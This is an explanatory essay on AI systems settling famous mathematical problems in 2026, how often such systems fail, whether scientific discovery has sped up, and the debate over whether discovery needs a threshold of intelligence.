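The new idea can be explained by treating each point as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. Such numbers come from factoring. Among the numbers a + bi with whole a and b, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. Erdős's grid gives points more neighbours one unit away by using more ordinary primes that split this way, but each extra prime makes the grid finer.

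The model used larger number systems instead. In a suitable system, a single ordinary prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and f can be as large as you like. One prime then gives a huge number of directions without making the grid finer. Alon, Bloom and colleagues show how to count them in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). If each pair of factors allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations, which fall into h classes, where h depends on the number system. Some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f / h combinations, and comparing these with one another gives at least that many numbers of size 1.

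This works only if h does not grow too fast and the points do not become too sparse. Theorems that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s guarantee an infinite sequence of number systems that meet both conditions. The members of each system form a regular grid in a space of 2f dimensions. A bounded piece of that grid, projected onto a plane, gives at most A^f points and, up to a factor of two, at least C^f unit distances, where C is slightly larger than A. The number of unit-distance pairs therefore grows at least as fast as n^(log C / log A), and the exponent stays above 1 however large f gets. In Alon and colleagues' shortened proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

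The model's proof was a new and inventive combination of parts that almost all existed already. Mathematicians had counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed number system, and they had used the same infinite sequences to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues say the new step was to apply the count while letting the number system grow without limit. The model's published reasoning includes the idea that the enormous complexity of such systems might be "a source of possible counterexamples". The proof was clumsier than necessary, because it relied on many ordinary primes, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough.

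People did little to single out the problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI staff were using to test a general-purpose reasoning model. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, after which people worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the explanation. OpenAI later reran the problem with different amounts of computing, and Understanding AI reports that even with the most computing, the model solved it only about half the time.

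The proof was checked thoroughly. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote a shorter proof and verified it themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two theorems from earlier work. A separate Lean version, about twice as long, assumes the same two.

Noga Alon thinks that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Most of them believed the conjecture, and they had some reason to, since Alon and two colleagues had proved in 2023 that it holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in a plane. A person looking for a counterexample would have needed both an interest in the problem and a command of algebraic number theory, and few people have both. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered an approach similar to the model's but dropped it because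 such attempts take a long time and often fail.

The model had the knowledge, and the risk of wasted effort did not hold it back. These advantages do not require it to think more deeply than a specialist. Gowers at first assumed that the AI had proved the conjecture, which would have needed major new ideas, and he wrote that learning it was a disproof "came as a big relief". Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove Erdős's conjecture if given a small hint, which is further evidence that the difficulty lay partly in knowing where to look.

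### From a strip of zeros to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, they all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

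AI systems approached the problem in three steps within four months. The first resulted from Sumner's request that Claude make a serious attempt at it. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The remaining zeros could still be almost anywhere in the strip.

In October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof shows no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Because these zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region at the edge that narrows as the imaginary part grows, not in a strip of fixed width.

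The October result limits how much the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the difference is at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The October result limits the difference there to roughly 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^12, which is a billion times smaller. Still, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result.

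Mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relies in part on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered. Leech and colleagues add that the proof includes a new sieve, a way of counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones, and that its main contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. So the model built a new tool, but used it with ideas number theorists already had. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

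It is hard to say how much computing this proof took. OpenAI's standard procedure that autumn used the equivalent of about three hours of its best public service for an average result. OpenAI said this proof came about differently, which Leech and colleagues take to mean it used far more. The proof is well checked. It has a Lean version, which a second person has replicated. The statement proved there takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so the program is unlikely to have proved something other than what people think it proved.

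In November, Alpöge and Claude found a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers a wider family of functions related to the zeta function. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the Lean code still lacked a complete human explanation on 25 November. Until mathematicians have one, they cannot tell whether the argument combines known methods, as the October proof did, or contains a new concept.

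### Other famous problems of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it. In July 2026, Alpöge and the model Claude Fable published a counterexample in three variables. To check it, one only has to calculate the stretching factor and confirm that two particular inputs give the same output, which no map can undo. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force, such as by trying a great many random candidates.

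In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the model proved them to be fatally flawed. People had already done some of the groundwork. According to Quanta Magazine, in 2013 the mathematicians Hou and Luo used computer models to find a flow in a cylinder that might make a related set of equations break down. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

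Results in computer science followed in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the obvious methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of n places, and the obvious methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The saving is tiny, less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers even if the new method had no extra steps. But it refutes the assumptions, so the arguments that relied on them no longer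 show that those other problems are hard.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, both have a huge number of terms for large tables. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026).

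On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, its axis stays where it is. Similarly, in any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation of a complex space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this is also true in the standard infinite-dimensional space, and Claude built a transformation for which it is not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

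| Problem | Open since | Settled in 2026 | How the answer came about | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | OpenAI model, given a batch of Erdős problems | Nine mathematicians, then Lean |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | Alpöge with Claude Fable | Short direct calculation |
| 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses | 1990s (3SUM) | October | Anthropic model, then two computer scientists | The same two computer scientists |
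| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 19th century | October | OpenAI model, outside its standard procedure | Lean, and number theorists |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | Alpöge guiding Claude | Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | November | Models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem | mid-20th century | December | Anthropic model | Anthropic researchers and proof checkers |

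Several of these answers are objects that nobody had managed to build: an arrangement of points, a map, a faster method, a transformation. The proofs about the zeta function and the permanent are evidence that AI systems are also good at proving that something holds in every case. So is OpenAI's wider October release, where Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among results on 372 problems.

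In a June profile that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao predicted a "big mathematics" in which people would do the creative parts and machines would do most of the technical grunt work. By October, those roles were reversed in some of the work. Radziwiłł, Dunn and other number theorists were trying to understand a proof that a model had found using their own techniques.

### Problems the models did not solve

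A list of famous successes does not show how often a system fails. Companies choose which problems to try, which attempts to show and which results to announce, and each choice can make a model look more reliable than it is. In its May announcement, for example, OpenAI did not say how many Erdős problems were in its test or how many the model failed to solve. In February 2026 OpenAI had submitted solutions to First Proof, a set of research problems meant to test AI systems. It acknowledged that, for some of the problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to present.

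Mathematicians objected to this practice in September, after OpenAI announced many results without giving details. AGMAI, an independent group that advises on AI and mathematics, surveyed the field and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks any company that publishes many results at once to state how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its model tried and failed to solve. It also asks for the prompts, time taken and estimated cost of each result.

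A week later OpenAI released its results on the 372 problems, along with figures for its attempts. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 research problems, so its success rate was about 9%. Leech and colleagues point out that this is far below the 45% OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. They also find that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, with special cases solved in another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

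The cost should also account for failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of computing on the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues put that, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computing, each result cost about 11 times as much, or $1,000 to $11,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for a year's work on one problem.

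Some of the results may turn out to be wrong. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Complete Lean proofs existed for 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Errors can also spread from one result to another. A 62-page paper in the release is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper's argument depends on two others from the release, neither of which had been independently confirmed at the time.

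Selection distorts estimates of how often these systems succeed and how much of mathematics is within their reach. It does not weaken the case that they make discoveries, because it cannot make a false theorem true. OpenAI measured the 50% success rate on the unit distance problem only after the model had solved the problem once, so selection affects that rate. The 9% is a better guide because it includes the failures, though it depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. Leech and colleagues note that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI systems made that ranking.

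The comparison with people is similarly biased in the other direction, because mathematicians publish theorems but seldom their abandoned attempts. Nobody knows how many people dropped an approach to the unit distance problem, as Tsimerman did. A person's success rate on famous open problems is surely far below 9% in any given week. But a mathematician who fails usually learns something about the problem and can return to it, and we can't tell from a published count of failures whether the model did.

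### Has discovery become faster?

Counting all discoveries in a field, whoever made them, avoids some of the selection problem. In August 2026, METR researchers tried this by having AI agents collect dated records of discoveries. They looked for a change in pace from January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might start to show. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in algorithm optimisation.

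Reported vulnerabilities in the data-transfer program cURL rose from nine in all of 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from six to 39 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. The pace has since risen further. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), from the technology site Clubic, puts the 2026 total for all software above 100,000 by mid-November.

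But many of these flaws matter little. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 were rated low severity. METR found that the number of flaws attackers exploit has grown much more slowly, and Clubic's article puts the share exploited near 1.4%. The count also depends on how hard people look. Companies spent far more on searching in 2026, and older tools would have found some of the extra flaws for the same money.

METR faced a different difficulty in mathematics, where nobody had a good measure of the normal pace. It used well-known lists of open problems, and by August AI had helped to solve three problems on them, including the Jacobian conjecture. Some lists are too short to show a trend. The last dated solution to one of David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 came in 1998, and people had solved only one of the Clay Institute's seven. Mathematician Ben Green's list has 100 problems, and mathematicians had settled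 13 of them in the seven years to 2025. Three more were settled by August, counting one that is only half solved. If solutions arrived at random at the old pace, the chance of three or more in seven months would be about one in ten.

The dates in the longer list of Erdős problems are unreliable because METR inferred them from the years of the papers cited, which the list's keeper, Thomas Bloom, had warned against. The list shows an acceleration, but it began in 2024, before AI had solved any of the problems, and METR has no good explanation for it. The number of new papers is no better a measure of discovery. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server, arXiv, doubled between January and July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. Since October, each author may submit only two papers a month, so the count now partly reflects that limit.

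The autumn's results remove much of this doubt. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on 28 August had solved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other long-standing open problems by 21 September. AI settled two of the Clay Institute's problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in about three months, after people had settled one in 26 years. At the earlier pace, the chance of settling two in three months would be well under one in 10,000. METR's cautious assessment of "some acceleration" was reasonable in August but out of date by November.

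In optimisation, by contrast, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven measures of progress it followed, which included the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the exponent for multiplying large tables of numbers. Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026. A language model is credited in only one change from that period, which made the program 0.6% faster. Several of the records for training small models include AI contributions, but none of those contributions was unusually large.

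METR found this surprising, since TTT-Discover had beaten the best human results on several optimisation problems for a few hundred dollars each. One possible reason is that companies keep improvements to their own algorithms secret. Another is that these series track problems on which many skilled people have competed for years, so the easy improvements have already been made. The refutation of the shortest paths hypothesis doesn't directly support either explanation, but it shows that a major theoretical advance can have no practical effect. It lowered an exponent by 0.0005, which won't make any program in use run faster.

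### Easy questions that the same models get wrong

The models of late 2026 also make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

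Because the researchers started from questions that models had failed, the exam makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use, whereas the companies' announcements make them look better. The exam is still informative, because a person with normal sight would not expect to lose marks on such questions.

Discovery also requires less consistency than routine work. A model that solves a problem half the time, as OpenAI's did with the unit distance conjecture, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. One success is enough for someone who wants a new theorem and has a proof checker, but someone who hands the model a routine job and doesn't check its work needs it to succeed every time. A system can therefore be very good at discovery and still be too unreliable for routine work. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks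 hide this because they measure a model's best performance and not its worst.

The gaps extend beyond pictures. In October 2026, the month OpenAI released its 372 results, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two strong models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

On the problems they solved, these systems went further than everyone who had tried, and in several cases further than any living specialist had thought possible. But they were much worse than ordinary people at other tasks. Even on the solved problems, people were sometimes better at the next step. Sawin simplified the unit distance proof and gave it a definite exponent soon after reading it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved on a proof that a model had given them.

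## Why do some researchers expect discovery to require a threshold of intelligence?

Researchers who expect a threshold usually mean one for a particular kind of discovery, such as founding a new theory. Other discoveries clearly don't require one. EQP proved the Robbins conjecture by combining equations, and FunSearch needed only a modest code model and many attempts. If these researchers are right, a system below the threshold could prove famous theorems for years without getting any closer to founding a new theory.

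These researchers disagree about what a system below the threshold would lack. Some think it would lack a general core of problem-solving ability, others the ability to invent concepts, and others the ability to keep learning and thinking between tasks. Such a system may also lack nothing, and long chains of reasoning may make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

### A core that arrives as a whole

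In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, began a series of written conversations about the dangers of advanced AI. They disagreed, among other things, about whether a system could become very good at science without becoming generally intelligent.

Yudkowsky thought that people prove theorems with the same reasoning their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another. On this view, a system that becomes very good at one such task becomes good at the others too, whether or not its developers want that. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well, which would also leave it able to drive blue ones.

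The comparison with chimpanzees supports the idea that this core arrives as a whole. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same design, yet chimpanzees have no science. Yudkowsky expected AI to go through sudden thresholds too. He thought GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, was a mass of memorised shallow patterns, well short of any such threshold.

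Ngo attributed the human jump partly to culture. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he argued that the shift was so sharp because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, whereas AI systems can learn it from humans. He expected few sudden thresholds in AI's effects on the world because people will fill in whatever the systems can't do. Ngo also pointed out that evolution did very little to fit human brains for science, so it should be easier to build a system as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at things evolution did select for, such as gaining power over others.

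Ngo's other argument was about people in the bottom tenth of measured intelligence, who have the general core that chimpanzees lack but are very unlikely to advance science. He expected narrow AI systems to overtake them at research. He thought it would then be surprising if narrow systems got stuck somewhere between those people and Einstein, because their brains and his are so alike. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected narrow systems would get stuck below even the least able people. He thought a person from the bottom tenth, with enough pay and practice, could learn to write more coherently than GPT-3 about a narrow subject.

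Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its arguments would be new or whether it had read them on the internet. He said a model with a good memory and some talent for paraphrase could repeat arguments without being able to do science.

Models have since passed the harder version of that test in mathematics, where the disproof of the unit distance conjecture contained an argument that no expert had made. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2021, when he said that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of a, b and a + b, by "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search". But he imagined a specialized system that learned patterns of proof by playing against itself, whereas OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with a general-purpose model.

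This is awkward for the idea of a core that arrives as a whole. If the models of 2026 have the core, it did not bring every other ability with it, because models of the same generation fail easy questions about pictures. If they lack it, some of the most prized results in mathematics don't require it. Ngo's prediction that people would fill the gaps fits the record better, since mathematicians posed the problems and Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

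Yudkowsky's example of something GPT-3 could not do was invent a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. None of the famous results of 2026 required that kind of invention.

### Communities that make new language

In September 2026, days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the sociologist Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that human intelligence lies in groups rather than in individual brains. English, for example, exists in the society that speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it changes. A group of scientists likewise develops its own language as it meets unforeseen problems. According to the article's summary, an AI that does not take part in such a community can never make a genuine scientific discovery.

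Collins allows one large exception. In what he calls a closed space, with fixed rules or clean data, a computer can find things that people have not found and perhaps could not. He counts chess, protein folding and mathematical problem-solving as closed. He contrasts these with BACON, a 1980s program credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and which observations to trust.

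Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain how scientists learn to make such decisions. Collins had sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them said that its author, a physics professor, clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. They all chose to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and it read like other papers by people who reject relativity. They had no rule for deciding which papers to ignore. They had learned to judge this as apprentices, mostly through conversation within a small group of experts.

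Collins and Thorne's other example is an early type of high-powered laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. Their lasers could work even if they did not know that the wire's length mattered. The explanation was published only later, so a model that learns from text could not have learned it until after scientists had built working lasers.

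Collins and Thorne also argue that language models often seem to get cleverer because people have written more about the subject. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a trivially altered version of a well-known probability puzzle. Models got it right a year or so later, after people had discussed it at length. This explanation may well be true of the puzzle, but a model could not have got the unit distance disproof from growing agreement in print, because the disproof contradicted what most experts believed.

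The proofs of 2026 don't refute Collins's view, because he makes an exception for closed spaces. But the exception also removes a great deal of science from his claim. He classes much of molecular biology as closed, because its researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities and only lack the time to explore them all. His claim then covers only research where people still dispute what counts as data.

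Even there, the obstacle he describes is access rather than intelligence. A system far cleverer than any physicist would also not know what was said in conversations it had never heard, and a less clever one might learn from them if physicists let it listen. Collins and Thorne accept that models able to follow speech could one day pick up this kind of knowledge, though they think it would require a structured apprenticeship.

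### Building a theory

The argument about concepts also arises in mathematics. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Sanderson described three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open: spot a connection between two existing fields, build a new theory, or work harder and produce an enormously long argument. He thought connecting fields suited language models because they know so many fields, but that building a theory was a different skill. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connects two large theories, and mathematicians had to develop both before anyone could ask whether they were connected.

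His main example is group theory, which grew out of the search for a formula to solve equations of degree five. Mathematicians had formulas for degrees two, three and four, and they looked for this one for centuries. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange saw that the problem had to do with symmetry. All the ways of rearranging the four letters in ab + cd give only three different expressions, ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc, which makes it possible to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To extend the method to degree five, Lagrange would have needed an expression in five letters with only three or four forms, and none exists.

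In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for solving equations of degree five. Évariste Galois, who died in a duel in 1832 at the age of 20, began to study the symmetries of an equation's solutions in their own right. Reviewers rejected his papers, which were hard to follow. Joseph Liouville recognised their value years after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan wrote a recognisably modern account of group theory around 1870, a century after Lagrange's work. Physicists later used groups to predict the existence of quarks.

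Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards would have given Galois no credit, since Abel had already settled the famous question and experts of the day saw no value in the rest of Galois's work. Patel suggested in the interview that checking a new concept can take a hundred years. Such a delay is a serious obstacle to training models to build theories. Sanderson tentatively suggests rewarding short explanations, so that a model gets a higher reward for reaching the same result with fewer and simpler ideas.

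In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy argues that compressing data cannot explain how Einstein reached general relativity, because there was very little data to compress. He thinks that language models are structurally incapable of such leaps and that an AI would need an internal simulation of the physical world to make them. Patel described the same discovery more optimistically, as a connection between special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces. If he is right, many great breakthroughs may be connections of the kind that models are already learning to make.

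In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a language model's concepts are fixed and only partly formed. The model can combine them in new ways, but it can't rework them to fit a new setting as people do. He predicted that a trained model would fail to recognise some new analogies that people would recognise easily. He also warned against assuming that a model understands a piece of mathematics because it writes what an expert would write, since the expert can also recognise the idea in an unfamiliar place, alter it and judge what would follow.

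In mathematics, the boundary is further away than he thought. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used a link between fields that very few specialists had tried. But it relied on existing number theory, so it does not show that a model can rework a concept.

### How often does a discovery need a new concept?

A model can do a great deal of science without inventing concepts. New concepts are rare and spread slowly, and most scientists spend their careers using other people's. The best evidence for this reply is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which did not need the new concepts that mathematicians had expected. Experts may often overestimate how much conceptual novelty a hard problem requires, because the only sign they have is that existing tools have failed so far, and those tools may have failed only because nobody combined them correctly.

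The reply does not cover the work of creating the questions. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that organising a field may require new concepts and a change in its central questions, as happened when scheme theory replaced classical algebraic geometry. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Up to August, essentially every headline result from systems that choose for themselves what to search for was the discovery of an object with some property. No collection of such objects would have amounted to group theory. Later results include proofs that something holds in every case, but those also answered existing questions.

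Nobody has a good test for the missing ability to produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A short program could print thousands of new definitions by combining known properties at random, and a few would probably be useful, so novelty alone is weak evidence of it. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who set its problems have no concrete proposal for measuring it.

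*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) avoids this problem by using a concept whose value mathematicians already know. The researchers built a system to work out and relate two definitions of the Euler characteristic, which in its simplest form is the number of a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces (8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for a cube). Leading commercial models did poorly on the similar task of noticing homology, a more general way of describing holes, in the same data. That test was done in March 2026 and needs repeating with current models.

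The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made the question harder to settle. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the proof's length at about 60,000 pages and expected most of it to prove unnecessary. That sounds like the enormously long argument Sanderson had imagined, but it could contain a new idea. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

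De Toffoli and Duede conclude in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument that gives people no insight is not a proof. This standard is stricter than Duede and Friedman's for discovery, which a packing program could meet. It also makes the objection less about the AI's abilities, because whether people understand an argument depends on how someone explains it as well as on how clever its author was. A model that finds a proof without a new concept may also find a shorter one later.

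### Learning and thinking between tasks

Gwern's essay gave another explanation for the missing discoveries. Developers stop adjusting a language model's weights when its training ends, so the model learns nothing from its later work. Gwern compared this to amnesia, and knew of no one who had produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. People also keep thinking when they aren't working on anything in particular, and an idea about a subject they dropped years ago can come to them unprompted, whereas a model computes only when someone gives it a task.

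Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop as a remedy. A program picks two items at random from a store of knowledge and asks a model to find a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go into the store and can be used in later pairs.

A store of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Wren's medical network of 113,000 items would give about 6.4 billion. Each idea added to it would create another 113,000, so the loop would never run out of pairs to try, but almost all of them would be worthless. Gwern guessed that daydreaming could cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight, which may be why no company had offered such a loop. He expected developers to use these loops privately to produce training data for cheaper models.

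The discoveries of 2026 show that this kind of amnesia does not make discovery impossible. The comparison also exaggerates the problem, because a model can reread what it has written during a task and forgets only when the task ends. It can therefore think at length about a long problem.

Gwern was right that models may fail to find things simply because nobody asks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, then solved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. Zvi's explanation is that the barrier is often just asking the right question. If so, a program that keeps asking questions would remove part of that barrier. OpenAI's run through about 4,000 research problems was a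 simple version of such a program, with people supplying the questions.

Learning from experience is harder to add. Understanding AI describes the gap as an inability to form new hunches from what a model encounters during use. Developers can give a model a database in which to keep notes. A comment on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives the example of a user's favourite colour, which the model can look up in any later conversation although its weights never change. The commenter asks whether this counts as continual learning. For facts, this works about as well as memory, but people often can't say what a hunch is based on, so there may be nothing to write down.

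TTT-Discover does update its model's weights as it works, but only with thousands of scored attempts at each problem. Benson-Tilsen anticipated this kind of difficulty in 2023, arguing that even a continually trained model would need far more examples than a person does, and so would not pick up new analogies quickly. Without a verifier, a model that trains on its own ideas will only reinforce the ideas it already has. The gap looks like a partly solved engineering problem where a verifier exists, but nobody has yet shown how to close it for questions without one.

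### Long chains of steps

A threshold can also appear when a model has every ability the task requires. If it gets each step of an n-step proof right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the proof with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | about 1 in 10^23 |
| 99% | 95% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
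| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 60.6% |

On a five-step task, raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% per step looks like ordinary progress. On a 50-step task, the same improvement takes the model from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. An observer who sees only finished 50-step proofs would think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

Repeated attempts make the threshold less sharp. With a proof checker to identify a correct proof, a model that gets 90% of steps right would need about 580 attempts at a 50-step proof for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a model that gets 99% right would need four. Checking along the way helps even more. If the weaker model corrected nine out of ten of its wrong steps, it would also get 99% of steps right and need only four attempts. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the argument, the budget and the quality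 of checking, as well as on the model's ability.

AI researchers have had a closely related dispute about their own measurements. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected many examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

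Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only when the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time scores about 3% on such a test, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to jump in ability by choosing a harsh enough measure.

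Later work supports a position between the two. Some jumps in ability are more than an effect of scoring, but a model that fails a test may still be close to passing it. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the measure gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a little extra training on a task could bring out an ability that a smaller model had seemed to lack.

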